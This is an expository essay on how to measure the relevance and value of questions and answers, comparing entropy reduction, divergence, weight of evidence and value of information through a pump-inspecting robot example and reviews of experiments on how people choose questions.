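A machine-learning system that chooses which examples a person should label can choose badly if it seeks information about the wrong quantity. A common method, BALD, picks the examples expected to reveal the most about the model's parameters. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that this is a weakness when the goal is prediction, because some parameters may matter only for inputs the system will never encounter. It proposes specifying the inputs of interest and measuring the expected information gain about their labels. In statistics, *On the Sample Information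 About Parameter and Prediction* (2011) likewise treats what data reveal about a parameter and what they reveal about a future observation as separate quantities.

The main problem with entropy arises when an agent scores a single answer instead of a question, because the entropy reduction, H(*T*) − H(*T* | *q*), can be negative. If the robot hears a rattle, the probability of a crack rises from 0.2 to 0.56. This is closer to an even chance, so entropy rises from 0.72 to 0.99 bits and the rattle scores −0.27, although it is the only result that should make the robot shut the pump down. Silence scores +0.19. A mechanic's report that moved the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 would score zero, because the robot would be as uncertain as before.

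This matters whenever an agent already knows the answer. *Prediction-Oriented Subsampling from Data Streams* (2025) considers a system that must decide which labelled examples to keep. Since the system knows each label, it can calculate the entropy reduction for that label instead of averaging over possible labels. An example can then get a negative score for making the system less sure of its predictions, even if the system had been sure of something false.

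### Change of belief

The Kullback-Leibler divergence avoids negative scores by measuring how far an answer moves the agent's probabilities, in whichever direction:

D(*q*) = Σ P(*t* | *q*) × log₂(P(*t* | *q*) / P(*t*))

The rattle now scores 0.44 bits and silence 0.03. The mechanic's report scores 1.2 bits instead of zero.

An agent can use either score to choose questions, because both give a question the same value when averaged over its possible answers, as Nelson (2005) points out in *Finding useful questions*. The two scores for an answer differ by Σ (P(*t* | *q*) − P(*t*)) × log₂(1/P(*t*)). This difference averages to zero because the agent's updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is, average to its present ones. For the rattle, 0.18 × 0.44 + 0.82 × 0.03 gives the same 0.1 bits as before. The choice of score matters only when the agent is judging a reply or a document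 it already has.

More abstract arguments also support measures of this kind. In *Measuring Questions*, Knuth starts from the fact that one question can completely answer another, as a finer question answers a coarser one. Knuth then shows that the degree to which one question answers another must take the form of a generalised entropy. In *Questions, Relevance and Relative Entropy*, Caticha represents each question by a probability distribution that leaves out the information the question requests. From three axioms, Caticha derives relative entropy (another name for the divergence) as the measure of one question's relevance to another.

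Divergence undervalues answers that confirm what the agent expected. Learning for certain that the pump is sound scores only 0.32 bits, because the robot already thought this likely. Hearing a rattle scores more, even though it leaves the robot unsure whether the pump is cracked. Divergence measures how much the robot's beliefs have changed, but an inquirer may also care how close the question is to being settled.

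### Weight of evidence

I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free information, also proposed a measure for a single hypothesis *g*. The weight of evidence that an answer *q* provides for *g* is

W(*g*, *q*) = log₂(P(*q* | *g*) / P(*q* | not *g*))

Cracked pumps rattle five times as often as intact ones, so a rattle has a weight of log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits in favour of a crack. This doesn't depend on how likely a crack was to begin with. If rattles on different days are independent given whether the pump is cracked, the weights of two rattles add up to 4.64 bits. According to van Rooij's *Pragmatic value and complex sentences*, Good credited the notion to Alan Turing, though it apparently goes back to Charles Peirce in 1878.

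Here are the scores for four things the robot might learn, all in bits:

| Answer | Probability of a crack afterwards | Entropy reduction | Divergence | Weight of evidence for a crack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rattles | 0.56 | −0.27 | 0.44 | 2.32 |
| It does not rattle | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.85 |
| It is cracked | 1 | 0.72 | 2.32 | +∞ |
| It is sound | 0 | 0.72 | 0.32 | −∞ |

The linguist Arthur Merin uses weight of evidence as a measure of relevance in conversation. As van Rooij explains, Merin sees the typical conversation as an open or tacit debate, in which one speaker argues for a proposition and the other argues against it. The sign of the weight then shows which speaker a remark helps. For a given hypothesis, weight of evidence ranks remarks in the same order as the plain difference between the hypothesis's probability after the remark and before it. (Van Rooij says that this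 is also true of a measure of Rudolf Carnap's. But that measure multiplies the difference by the probability of the remark, so it can rank an unlikely but conclusive remark below a likely but feeble one.)

A signed score suits a lawyer better than a pump inspector. Silence gets a negative score because it counts against a crack, but evidence that the pump is sound is just as useful to an inspector. One remedy is to ignore the sign and average the size of the weight over a question's possible answers. Nelson examines this measure, called log diagnosticity, along with a version that leaves out the logarithm. Both are infinite for any question that has some chance of ruling out a hypothesis. A test that shows a crack for certain once in a million tries, and otherwise reveals almost nothing, would get the same infinite score as a full inspection. Diagnosticity had been popular for decades, and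 Good once noted that it appeared in his first book and at least 32 other publications. Nelson found that people's choices of questions strongly contradicted its predictions, and rejects it both as a standard and as a description of what people do.

The measure is also awkward with more than two hypotheses. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014) notes that one then has to compare them in pairs. Eight suppliers make 28 pairs, and a clue might favour a supplier in some of its pairs but not in others.

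### What people find helpful

Warstadt and Agha, in *Testing Bayesian measures of relevance in discourse*, tested entropy reduction and divergence against people's judgments. They also tested a standard yes-or-no theory from linguistics, in which a reply is relevant only if it rules out at least one answer to the question.

Warstadt and Agha wrote 150 short dialogues from ten yes-or-no questions, each with three background stories and five replies. In one, a burglar asks an accomplice whether anyone is inside a house. Depending on the story, the family seems to be on holiday, often goes out to dinner at this time, or usually watches television together. The replies range from a definite "yes" to the remark that the house has two entrances. Some participants estimated the probability that the answer was "yes" before seeing the reply, others did so after seeing it, and others rated how helpful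 the reply was. Each dialogue received three judgments of each kind. They then dropped 32 dialogues on which participants disagreed widely.

The yes-or-no theory matched participants' ratings poorly. "I heard voices coming from inside" doesn't rule out an empty house, so by that theory it is no more relevant than the remark about the entrances, but participants rated its relevance 0.96 out of 1. Their ratings of replies that were neither conclusive nor irrelevant covered the whole scale.

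The two measures from information theory were only somewhat better. Warstadt and Agha calculated how well each measure's ranking of the replies matched the ranking by helpfulness, with 1 being a perfect match. Entropy reduction scored 0.34 and divergence 0.37. Two simple baselines did better. The probability of "yes" after the reply scored 0.57, and the size of the change in that probability scored 0.54.

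Individual replies show what went wrong. Here divergence is on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Reply | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Divergence | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the house? There are voices inside | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Anyone in the house? Yes, if two cars are in the driveway | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Did Tony buy Ethan a cookbook? He was asking for cookbook recommendations | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

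The voices increase the burglar's uncertainty, so their entropy reduction is −0.43. Divergence handles this case well but gives a low score to the cookbook reply, which supports something the participants already believed. The reply about the cars barely changes the probability, but it helps the burglar decide where to look next, which none of the measures takes into account.

The highest-scoring baseline did well largely because of the study's design. Warstadt and Agha wrote every reply either to favour "yes" or to leave the matter open, so a high probability of "yes" often meant that the reply was helpful. On a set that also included replies favouring "no", this baseline would treat every convincing "no" as unhelpful. It can fail even on the existing set. When the reply to the cookbook question was that Ethan's sister had given him fuzzy socks, participants still put the chance of a cookbook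 at 0.72 but rated the reply's helpfulness at 0.

Warstadt and Agha suggest testing a measure based on the same likelihood ratio as weight of evidence. One reason it might work is that the background stories had almost no effect on helpfulness, and weight of evidence doesn't depend on prior probabilities either. But it would not solve the cookbook problem. By the participants' probabilities, the voices have a weight of about 3.5 bits and Tony's request for recommendations only 0.7, yet the two replies got nearly the same rating.

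### The gap between "yes" and "no"

A simpler measure for yes-or-no questions compares the conclusions that the two answers would support. Storks, Bar-Yossef and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent and Coherent Procedural Mistake Detection*, used it to score questions generated by models that interpret images. The model gets a written instruction and one frame of video, then generates and answers questions about the frame before judging whether the person in the video has carried out the instruction. A separate language model estimates the probability that the person has succeeded if the answer to a question is "yes" and if it is "no". The question's relevance is the absolute difference between the two probabilities. If the instruction is to put cut tomatoes in a bowl, "Are there tomatoes in the bowl?" scores high and "Is the bowl blue?" scores low.

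This measure is easy to compute because it needs no estimate of how likely each answer is, but it can therefore score a question highly even when its informative answer is unlikely. Asking whether the pump rattles has a gap of about 0.43 (0.56 − 0.12, calculated before rounding). Suppose one pump in a thousand has broken in two, and that all of these count as cracked. Asking whether the pump is in two pieces has a gap of 0.80, because a "yes" would prove that it is cracked. But the answer will almost certainly be "no", so the question's information gain is only 0.002 bits, compared with 0.1 bits for the rattle question.

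Storks and colleagues add a score for informativeness, which is 1 minus the entropy of the success probability after the answer. This score reflects all the answers so far, so a pointless question can score well if earlier answers were conclusive. To correct for this, they multiply the score by relevance when choosing among candidate questions. For the model LLaVA, choosing questions this way from a pool enlarged using human-written examples raised average relevance from 40.3% to 75.5% and accuracy from 60.7% to 67.8%. A majority vote of human judges was right 72.0% of the time on a sample of the same task. The benefit was smaller for two other models, and for Llama 3 accuracy rose only from 61.0% to 61.7%.

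Storks and colleagues then trained LLaVA to write questions that score well. Relevance reached 95.0%, but the best accuracy fell to 64.2%. They suspect that the questions had become too hard to answer. One was whether soil had been placed around a seedling with the trowel in the person's hand. To answer it, a model has to work out how four things in the picture are related. The gap is calculated as if the answer will be correct, so one question that covers everything can score higher than several simple ones that the model could answer reliably.

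### Questions the agent would ask

The measures described so far also do not account for whether an answer is true. A false report that the pump is sound removes as much uncertainty as a true one. Floridi (2007), in *Understanding Epistemic Relevance*, argues that false content cannot be relevant at all. On this account, if a train leaves at 13:15, being told that it leaves at 14:25 is merely a nuisance.

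Floridi begins with the common idea that information is relevant to someone who has asked for it. On this definition, relevance has no degrees, and information is irrelevant whenever the person has not thought to ask for it. Relevance can vary by degree if it is measured as the probability that the person asks multiplied by the probability that the information is an adequate answer, meaning accurate and precise. But this measure is still low for vital news that the person has no reason to ask about.

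Floridi next considers whether she *would* ask if she had the information. This leads to a version of a paradox in Plato's *Meno*, since someone who already has the information no longer needs to ask for it. The final account therefore supposes only that she hears there may be some news. If she doesn't already ask the question, the relevance of information *i* is

R(*i*) = P(she would ask, if told there might be news) × P(*i* is an adequate answer)

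If she does ask, the first factor is 1. Someone who hears that a meeting has changed will probably ask how, so the information that it has been cancelled is highly relevant to her. Floridi uses this to explain why "you didn't ask" is a poor excuse. If Peter knows that his friend Mary has lost her job and she doesn't, he ought at least to tell her that something may have happened.

Floridi also leaves out the effort of processing information, which lowers relevance in Wilson and Sperber's theory. Floridi argues that the information that is hardest to get is sometimes the most relevant. Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, explore how to model Wilson and Sperber's theory with probabilities.

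Allo (2014), in *Relevant Information and Relevant Questions*, raises a problem about questions that contain other questions. A piece of information should be at least as relevant as any of its parts, but a question can be less worth asking than one of its sub-questions. Suppose the robot would very probably ask whether the pump is cracked, but would hardly ever ask both who made it and whether it is cracked. If the score for "Acme made it, and it is cracked" depends on the larger question, it will be lower than the score for "It is cracked", even though the longer answer includes the shorter one. Adding up scores over several questions would avoid this, but Allo notes that it requires deciding how to count pieces of information that depend on one another. Allo also observes that Floridi's use of probabilities brings the account closer to one of ideally rational agents, and distinguishes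 needing to ask the right questions from being able to ask them.

That distinction limits how a software agent could use the account. An assistant could use it to decide what to tell its user, by predicting what the user would ask. It is much less useful to an agent deciding what to ask, because the agent would have to predict its own questions in order to choose them.

### Possibilities nobody had considered

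An agent cannot ask about something that has never occurred to it. Franke and de Jager's *The Relevance of Awareness* gives the example of Bob, a baker deciding whether to make Alice a birthday cake. Baking is worth 1 if she likes cake and 0.5 if she doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Bob is 60% sure that she likes cake, baking is worth 0.8. Then Alice asks whether he has considered that the eggs might be off. A cake with bad eggs is worth −5, so Bob should now decide against baking if he thinks the chance of bad eggs is above about 14%.

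Alice has added states to Bob's decision problem without telling him that any state is false. Ordinary updating cannot add states. Entropy and divergence compare probabilities over a fixed set of states, and the divergence is undefined if a state that had zero probability becomes possible.

Franke and de Jager solve this by giving Bob two layers of belief. A background model contains every possibility and its probability, and an awareness state picks out the ones he is considering. Alice's remark adds bad eggs to the awareness state, and the background model supplies their probability. She could also point out a new act, such as baking shortbread for a sure 0.4, or a possible consequence, such as an allergic reaction to it. An addition is relevant if an act that was best before it is no longer best after it. The allergy is irrelevant, since Bob is allergic only to nuts, but Alice had good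 reason to mention it because he might have forgotten to check.

This measure uses utilities, so an agent without them can't use it in place of the value of information. It does show that the other measures leave something out. Its difficulty is that the background model must include a probability for bad eggs before anyone has thought of them.

### Choosing the target

All these measures except Franke and de Jager's need something to be relevant *to*, whether that is a target question, a hypothesis or a question the agent would ask. The main objection is that choosing it brings the agent's goals back in. Van Rooij accepts that entropy reduction makes relevance depend on "a human concern, or a goal". The robot has reason to prefer "Is it cracked?" to "Who made it?" only because it has to run the pump, not file a warranty claim. Goals also affect how finely to divide the target. If the target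 distinguishes hairline cracks from wide ones, telling them apart counts as information, even if the robot would shut the pump down either way.

Defenders can reply that naming a topic takes much less than a full utility function. The robot can take the pump's condition as its target without knowing whether the loss from running a cracked pump would be 30 or 3. The operator, the manufacturer and an insurer would value the outcomes differently but could agree that the pump's condition is the question. A scientist may be able to name a topic without being able to list any acts. Nelson describes measures such as information gain as "disinterested" utility functions, useful when no immediate action is required. Van Rooy, building on work by José Bernardo, shows that information gain is the value of information for an agent rewarded in a certain way for accurate probabilities. Still, nobody has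 to estimate that reward separately for each topic.

The reply works well for a single topic but less well for two. Suppose the robot's target is both the pump's condition and its supplier, with a combined entropy of 3.72 bits. Asking about the supplier would remove 3 bits, and asking about the crack would remove only 0.72. The robot would therefore ask about the supplier first, even if the supplier hardly matters. To prevent this, someone would have to decide how many bits about the supplier are worth one bit about the crack, which is already a judgment of utility.

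## When do relevance and utility pick different questions?

An agent whose only task is to state its probabilities will rank questions in the same order whether it uses information gain or the value of information. Van Rooy explains this with the example of a weather forecaster who has to decide what chance of rain to announce. People complain more about a storm nobody predicted than about a predicted storm that never arrived, so a forecaster who wants to avoid complaints will overstate the chance of rain. The forecaster's clients therefore need a payment system that rewards honest forecasts.

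The obvious system, which rewards the robot with whatever probability its report gave to the pump's true condition, gives it a reason to overstate its confidence. If the robot believes there is an 80% chance that the pump is sound and reports that, its expected reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it pretends to be certain that the pump is sound, its expected reward is 0.8.

Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, solved the problem by placing two conditions on the reward. The agent must do best by reporting its actual probabilities (honesty), and the only reported probability that affects the reward must be the one given to the true answer (locality). If the target question has at least three answers and the reward varies smoothly, only a logarithmic reward meets both conditions. An agent that gave probability *r*(*t*) to the true answer *t* must then receive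 *k* log₂ *r*(*t*) + *B*(*t*), where *k* is a positive constant and *B*(*t*) doesn't depend on the report.

The value of a question then follows in a few steps:

1. If honesty is best, the agent can't gain by moving a sliver of reported probability from one answer to another. For every answer, its probability multiplied by the slope of the reward at that probability must therefore give the same number.
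2. With three or more answers, one answer's probability can change while another's stays fixed, so this number must be a constant. The slope is then proportional to 1/*r*(*t*), which is the slope of a logarithm.
3. An honest agent's expected reward now is −*k* H(*T*) plus the average of *B*(*t*), because Σ P(*t*) log₂ P(*t*) is the entropy with its sign reversed.
4. After an answer *q*, it is −*k* H(*T* | *q*) plus the average of *B*(*t*) on the updated probabilities.
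5. Averaging over the answers and subtracting the present figure removes the *B* terms, because updated probabilities average to the present ones. What remains is *k* × (H(*T*) − Σ P(*q*) H(*T* | *q*)), or *k* times the information gain.

If *k* is 1 and the *B* terms are zero, the robot's expected reward for an honest report is −0.72. Listening for a rattle raises the expected reward by 0.1, which is also the information gain in bits.

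Van Rooy concludes that utility comes down to entropy reduction when only truth is at stake. This conclusion depends on locality, the requirement that a report's reward depend only on the probability it gave to the true answer. Suppose a pump could be sound, slightly cracked or badly cracked, and is sound. A report that splits its probability equally between "sound" and "slightly cracked" earns the same reward as one that splits it equally between "sound" and "badly cracked". That is reasonable for a judge of forecasts, but less so for someone who has to run the pump. And if the only possible answers are "sound" and "cracked", locality doesn't exclude any rewards, because the probability of one answer determines the probability of the other. Other rewards that encourage honest reports are then available, and they can rank questions differently.

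The measure of a question's value changes with the act the agent has to perform. *Changes in Utility as Information* credits I. J. Good with discussing the logarithmic case in 1969. It also considers an agent that has to name the true answer and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For this agent, the value of a question is the expected increase in its chance of being right.

### Two tests for one pump

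The robot normally has to run the pump or shut it down. Suppose it has time for one of two tests:

| Test and result | Chance of this result | Probability of a crack afterwards | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "clear" | 1/6 | 0 | Run |
| A: no verdict | 5/6 | 0.24 | Run |
| B: low reading | 1/2 | 0.1 | Run |
| B: high reading | 1/2 | 0.3 | Shut |

Test A is more informative than test B. The entropy of the pump's condition starts at 0.722 bits. After test A it is 0 or 0.795 bits, depending on the result, which averages 0.663, so the information gain is about 0.059 bits. After test B it is 0.469 or 0.881 bits, which averages 0.675, for a gain of about 0.047.

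But test A is worth nothing, because the robot runs the pump whatever the result. Test B is worth 1. After a low reading, the robot runs the pump and gets 6, and after a high reading, it shuts the pump down and gets 0. The average is 3, compared with 2 for running the pump without testing.

The rankings differ because information gain counts every shift in belief, while the value of information counts only shifts that cross a point where the best act changes. For this pump, that point is a 0.25 probability of a crack. A "clear" result from test A is conclusive, but it doesn't change what the robot was going to do. The two criteria still agree on any test with no information gain about the pump's condition. The payoffs here depend only on that condition, so such a test can't change the best act and has no value.

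Test A is the better test for some decisions. Suppose the pump carries acid, and running it while cracked loses 190 instead of 30. The robot should then run it only if the probability of a crack is below 0.05. Without a test, it shuts the pump down and gets 0. Test A has a 1/6 chance of returning "clear", which lets the robot run the pump and earn 10, so the test is worth 10/6, or about 1.67. Test B is worth nothing, because even a low reading leaves the probability of a crack at 0.1, which is still too high to run the pump.

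Relevance and utility can pick different questions even when payoffs are equal. *What Makes a Good Query?* (Meder, Crupi and Nelson, 2022) describes a specimen that has a 70% chance of belonging to species A and a 30% chance of belonging to species B. Someone can look at its eye or its claw before naming the species, and only accuracy matters. The claw yields more information on average, 0.19 bits compared with 0.10 for the eye. But species A is more likely whichever type of claw the specimen has (51% or 95%), so looking at the claw leaves accuracy at 70%. One type of eye, found on 11% of specimens, makes species B more likely, so looking at the eye raises accuracy to 77%.

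### Do people take payoffs into account?

Meder and Nelson (2012), in *Information search with situation-specific reward functions*, describe as "distinctly wrong" the intuition that one should first find out the truth as accurately as possible and consider payoffs only when making the final choice. To test whether people follow it anyway, they used a computer search to find two artificial environments in which the best question for accuracy was a poor one for earning money, and vice versa.

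In the first experiment, participants learned to sort pictures of plankton into two species using two features, such as the eye and the claw, with a smiley or frowning face as feedback. Training continued until they almost always chose the more likely species or about two hours had passed. They then did ten trials for money, with both features hidden, and could uncover one before naming the species. Some participants earned €2 for every correct answer. Others earned €2 for correctly identifying one species and €1 or €0.20 for the other, depending on the environment.

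Checking one feature, here called the accuracy feature, always led to more correct answers than checking the other, the money feature. When both species paid the same, checking the accuracy feature also earned more money. When pay was unequal, checking the money feature earned more, and checking the accuracy feature earned practically no more than guessing without checking either. In one environment, for example, 12% of specimens had a form of the money feature found only in the lower-paid species, and the other form left the two species about equally likely. When one species pays twice as much, a participant should name it whenever its probability is above one third, so only seeing the rare form should change the answer.

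The payoffs had no visible effect. Among participants with equal pay, 27 of 39 mostly uncovered the accuracy feature, and so did 28 of 38 with unequal pay.

In the second experiment, a new group trained with unequal points, so they sometimes had to name the less likely species to score well. Only 43 of 80 reached the required standard, compared with 80 of 91 in the first experiment. One person who fell short said, "It feels weird to be wrong." Of those 43, all 20 with unequal pay went on to uncover mostly the money feature, but so did 21 of the 23 with equal pay, for whom it improved neither accuracy nor earnings. In a third experiment, the same 43 people read the probabilities and payoffs for a similar problem about aliens and showed no consistent preference for either feature.

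Meder and Nelson suggest that people learn an efficient order for checking features during training and stick to it when the payoffs change. Participants' estimates of the probabilities were mostly good, so ignorance of the odds doesn't explain the results. Information gain doesn't explain them either, because it favours the accuracy feature in one environment and the money feature in the other. Risk aversion can't explain the second experiment, since with equal pay the accuracy feature's earnings were both higher and less variable.

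Habit seems to explain the wrong choices better than low stakes do. In the first experiment, choosing the wrong feature under unequal pay cost only 6 to 12 cents a trial on average. But in one environment of the second experiment, nine of the ten participants with equal pay mostly chose a feature that cost them 36 cents a trial. If habit is the cause, it could help to train people such as doctors and airport screeners with the payoffs they will face at work.

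A different game gave more support to information gain. In *Does the utility of information influence sampling behavior?*, Markant and Gureckis (2012) had participants look for hidden shapes by uncovering squares on a grid. When ready, they stopped and painted in the squares they thought belonged to the shapes. Each uncovered square added one point to the score and each painting error added two, and the goal was the lowest possible score.

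Markant and Gureckis compared participants' choices with information gain about which arrangement of shapes was the true one, and with expected savings, the reduction in the expected cost of painting errors minus the cost of looking. The two measures can differ when shapes vary in size. Suppose there are three equally likely rectangles, and a look at an empty square rules one out. The information gained is the same whichever rectangle is ruled out. But ruling out the smallest leaves eight squares in doubt, while ruling out the largest leaves only four, so a player should care more about ruling out the largest.

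In an earlier experiment with rectangles, information gain and expected savings ranked the squares too similarly for the results to distinguish between the two measures. Markant and Gureckis therefore had 16 students play 30 games each in which the hidden shape was a letter, L or D in some games and C or U in others. The students chose one of the five best squares by information gain about 57% of the time, and one of the five best by expected savings 35% of the time. Information gain fitted every student's choices better than expected savings did. The students were still careful about costs in one respect, uncovering more squares than they needed in only 4% of games.

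Markant and Gureckis's explanation is that reducing uncertainty is a good general-purpose strategy. People can follow it even when they can't easily predict the losses that remaining uncertainty will cause, and in many settings, such as the game with rectangles, it leads to much the same choices as taking those losses into account.

### The questions people invent

Those participants could only choose what to uncover, but in *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018) let people ask any question that had a short answer. The task was a version of the game Battleship, with three ships on a grid of 36 squares and about 1.6 million possible layouts. Forty people saw 18 partly uncovered boards and wrote one question about each. Rothe and colleagues translated 605 of the questions into small computer programs to calculate each one's value.

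People asked inventive questions, such as whether two ships were touching or parallel, and only 13% of their questions were about a single square. But hardly anyone asked the best questions. On every board, the most common level of information gain was well below the highest that anyone achieved. The correlation between how often people asked a question and how good it was averaged only 0.16 for information gain and 0.04 for expected savings, measured here as the expected reduction in painting errors.

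People seem to find it much easier to recognise a good question than to think of one. When 45 other participants ranked six of the questions for each board, their rankings correlated on average 0.89 with information gain and 0.78 with expected savings.

The measures rank some questions differently. If nobody knows where the red ship is, asking how long it is rules out many layouts but helps little with painting it. In a comparison that allowed for random guessing, expected savings explained the top choices of 36 of the 45 people better than information gain did, even though information gain had the higher average correlation. In a further experiment, where participants received the answer to their chosen question and earned money for painting correctly, expected savings was the better fit for 30 of 41.

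This reverses the result from the letter game. Rothe and colleagues suggest that questions in ordinary language bring out the difference between the measures more clearly. The number of questions may also matter. In the letter game, players could keep looking, so calculating the savings from one look as if it were the last could misstate its value. In the Battleship experiment with payment, people painted the board straight after one answer, so the same calculation was correct. Some of the apparent indifference to payoffs in the letter game may therefore have been sensible preparation for later looks.

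People also adjust readily to a change of subject. In *Asking goal-oriented questions and learning from answers* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2019), 40 participants ranked questions about similar boards after being given a goal, such as finding out the size of each ship. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with information gain about that goal, but only 0.42 with information gain about the whole board. Together with the plankton results, this suggests that telling people what to find out changes their questions more reliably than telling them the penalty for each mistake.

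### When the decision is still unknown

Bernardo used information gain because scientists seldom have a clear idea of the utility of their results. An agent may likewise have to collect information before knowing what the information will be used for. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. She may have to decide whether to carry an umbrella, whether to drive or whether to accept a bet, but she doesn't know which decision she will face. The less accurate her probability is, the more likely she is to choose badly, so she can put a value on accuracy by averaging over the decisions she might face.

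Levinstein uses a theorem of the statistician Mark Schervish to show that, under natural assumptions, this average has the form of an honest score. So an agent with only practical aims has a reason to care about accuracy before it has a particular decision in mind. But the right score depends on which decisions the agent expects to face, and it may not be the logarithmic one.

Suppose the robot must choose between tests A and B today, and will learn tomorrow whether the pump will carry water or acid. Test A is worth 0 if the pump carries water and 1.67 if it carries acid, while test B is worth 1 for water and 0 for acid. Test A is the better choice only if the chance of acid is above 0.375, but it has the higher information gain whatever that chance is.

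The robot might know even less, and think that the probability at which its best act changes is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the losses from the two possible mistakes always add up to the same total, the right measure of accuracy is then the Brier score, the squared distance between a probability and the truth. The robot's expected Brier score before any test is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and lower is better. Test A would reduce it to 0.152 and test B to 0.150, so test B is slightly better. Test A does better on the logarithmic score because that score gives extra weight to decisions that depend on probabilities close to 0 or 1. This weighting suits an agent that expects to deal with rare disasters.

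Uncertainty about future decisions is a good reason to value accuracy in general, but isn't enough to justify measuring accuracy in bits. The agent still has to consider, at least roughly, what kinds of decisions it is likely to face.

### Wrong payoffs and difficult calculations

A second argument for relevance is that an agent may have the wrong utilities. Suppose the pump carries acid but the robot thinks it carries water. The robot would calculate that it should choose test B, which would be worth nothing to a robot that knew about the acid. If it had used information gain instead, it would have chosen test A, the right test for acid.

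This helps only if someone corrects the mistake before the robot acts. If nobody does, the robot will run the pump whatever test A shows, at an expected loss of 30. With test B, it will shut the pump down after a high reading, which reduces the expected loss to 5. The supposedly worthless test B is therefore worth 25 to a robot that acts on the wrong payoffs. Choosing questions by information gain doesn't protect an agent from misjudged payoffs if it then uses those payoffs to choose its act.

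A stronger argument for information gain is that it takes less computation. Both measures require the agent to predict the possible answers and update its probabilities, but the value of information also requires it to work out the best act after each answer. Rothe and colleagues could run one of their analyses of expected savings on only six of their 18 boards because it took so much computing. An agent can sometimes find the question with the highest information gain just by counting. Meder and colleagues point out that in the game of twenty questions with equally likely candidates, it is the question that comes closest to splitting the candidates in half.

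Information gain can also be the better guide when an agent asks several questions in sequence. In the game of guessing a number between 1 and 100, "Is it above 50?" and "Is it 17?" have the same value if the player has to guess immediately after the answer. Their information gains are 1 bit and 0.08 bits, so information gain identifies the better opening. But the most informative first question is not always the most efficient one to start with, as Meder and colleagues show with a sorting task. People could learn the better opening in that task, but they often needed dozens or hundreds of trials.

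This convenience leads to wasted questions. A robot that has time for only one test and chooses test A gives up the expected gain of 1 from test B. More time doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that pursues information gain has a reason to keep testing as long as any uncertainty remains. If the probability of a crack in the water pump is 0.1, a test that would move it to 0.05 or 0.15 still provides information, even though the robot would run the pump either way. Nor can the agent decide when to stop by subtracting the utility lost by running a test from the information gained, because information gain is measured in bits, not units of utility.

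The waste matters less if the agent will use the information again. A pump's condition, recorded in a maintenance log, may inform many later decisions, including some that nobody has thought of yet, so a test that changes nothing today may still be worth running. A robot that has to start the pump in the next minute and will never see it again has no later use for the result. For that robot, test B is clearly the better choice, provided its payoffs are roughly right.

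## Does scoring an answer by its utility favour good news?

The robot chooses between tests A and B by scoring the questions before they are answered. It can also score an answer once it has one, and there are two common ways to do this. Both start with the best expected utility after the answer. The change in best expected utility subtracts the best expected utility before the answer. The value of sample information (VSI) instead subtracts the updated expected utility of the act that was best before the answer, so it counts only what the robot gains by switching acts.

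Here are both scores for the question of whether the pump is cracked, which the robot asks when its best act is to run the pump:

| Answer | Probability | Best expected utility before | Best expected utility after | Running the pump, after | Change | VSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 10 | +8 | 0 |
| Cracked | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | −30 | −2 | 30 |
| Average | | 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

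The change score favours good news. It ranks "sound" far above "cracked", although "sound" doesn't change what the robot does and "cracked" saves it from a loss of 30. VSI ranks them the other way round. But both scores average 6, the question's value of information, so a robot that averages over the answers will choose the same questions with either score.

### Why the averages agree

Van Rooy proves that the two averages are always equal. As before, let *a*\* be the act that is best now.

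1. The average change is Σ P(*q*) × (max EU(*a* | *q*) − EU(*a*\*)), where the maximum is over the acts.
2. EU(*a*\*) is the same whatever the answer, so the average change equals Σ P(*q*) × max EU(*a* | *q*), minus EU(*a*\*).
3. An act's expected utility now is the average of its expected utilities after the answers, so EU(*a*\*) = Σ P(*q*) × EU(*a*\* | *q*).
4. Putting this into step 2 gives Σ P(*q*) × (max EU(*a* | *q*) − EU(*a*\* | *q*)), which is the average VSI.

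The proof also shows that, for a single answer, the change equals VSI plus EU(*a*\* | *q*) − EU(*a*\*), where the difference is how much the answer raises or lowers the expected utility of the old act. When the robot hears "sound", VSI is 0 and the value of running the pump rises from 2 to 10, so the change is 0 + 8 = +8. When it hears "cracked", VSI is 30 and the value of running the pump falls from 2 to −30, so the change is 30 − 32 = −2. The shift in the old act's value causes the good-news bias, and it averages to zero over the answers to any question.

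The bias therefore affects how an agent rates answers but not how it chooses among questions. It would affect that choice only if the agent stopped averaging over possible answers and instead rated each question by, say, its most welcome answer.

The original papers use the symbol UV ("utility value") for both scores, so a reader comparing the papers has to check the formulas to tell which score is meant. In the paper with the proof, van Rooy writes UV for VSI and UV\* for the change. Van Rooy's *Quality and Quantity of Information Exchange* (2003) uses UV for the change. Benz's *Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers* (2004) uses UV first for VSI and then, two pages later, for the change.

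### Scores that leave out the luck

VSI removes the good-news bias, but it is zero for an answer that rightly confirms a choice. Benz gives the example of an oil company that plans to build a platform off Alaska but could build off Brazil instead. If exploratory drilling finds a huge field off Alaska and a tiny one off Brazil, the result has a VSI of zero. It would be positive only if the result made Brazil look better than Alaska. Van Rooy therefore prefers the change score, which is positive when an answer strengthens the case for the act the agent already favoured.

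Whether zero is the right score depends on the score's purpose. Zero is correct if the company wants to know how much the drilling result added to its profits, because it would have built off Alaska anyway, but it seems wrong if the company's geologists want to know whether the result is worth reporting.

Another remedy is to use the absolute value of the change score. Bad news then counts as much as equally good news, but news that has no bearing on the choice also counts. Whether the operator will pay the bonus makes no difference to what the robot should do, so asking about it is worth nothing. But either answer changes the robot's best expected utility by 2.5, so the question's average score is 2.5.

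So the absolute change, unlike the other two scores, can distort the choice among questions. Listening for a rattle is worth 2.2 and test B is worth 1. But the absolute change averages about 2.9 for listening and 3 for test B, so a robot that chose by absolute change would pick test B, the worse test.

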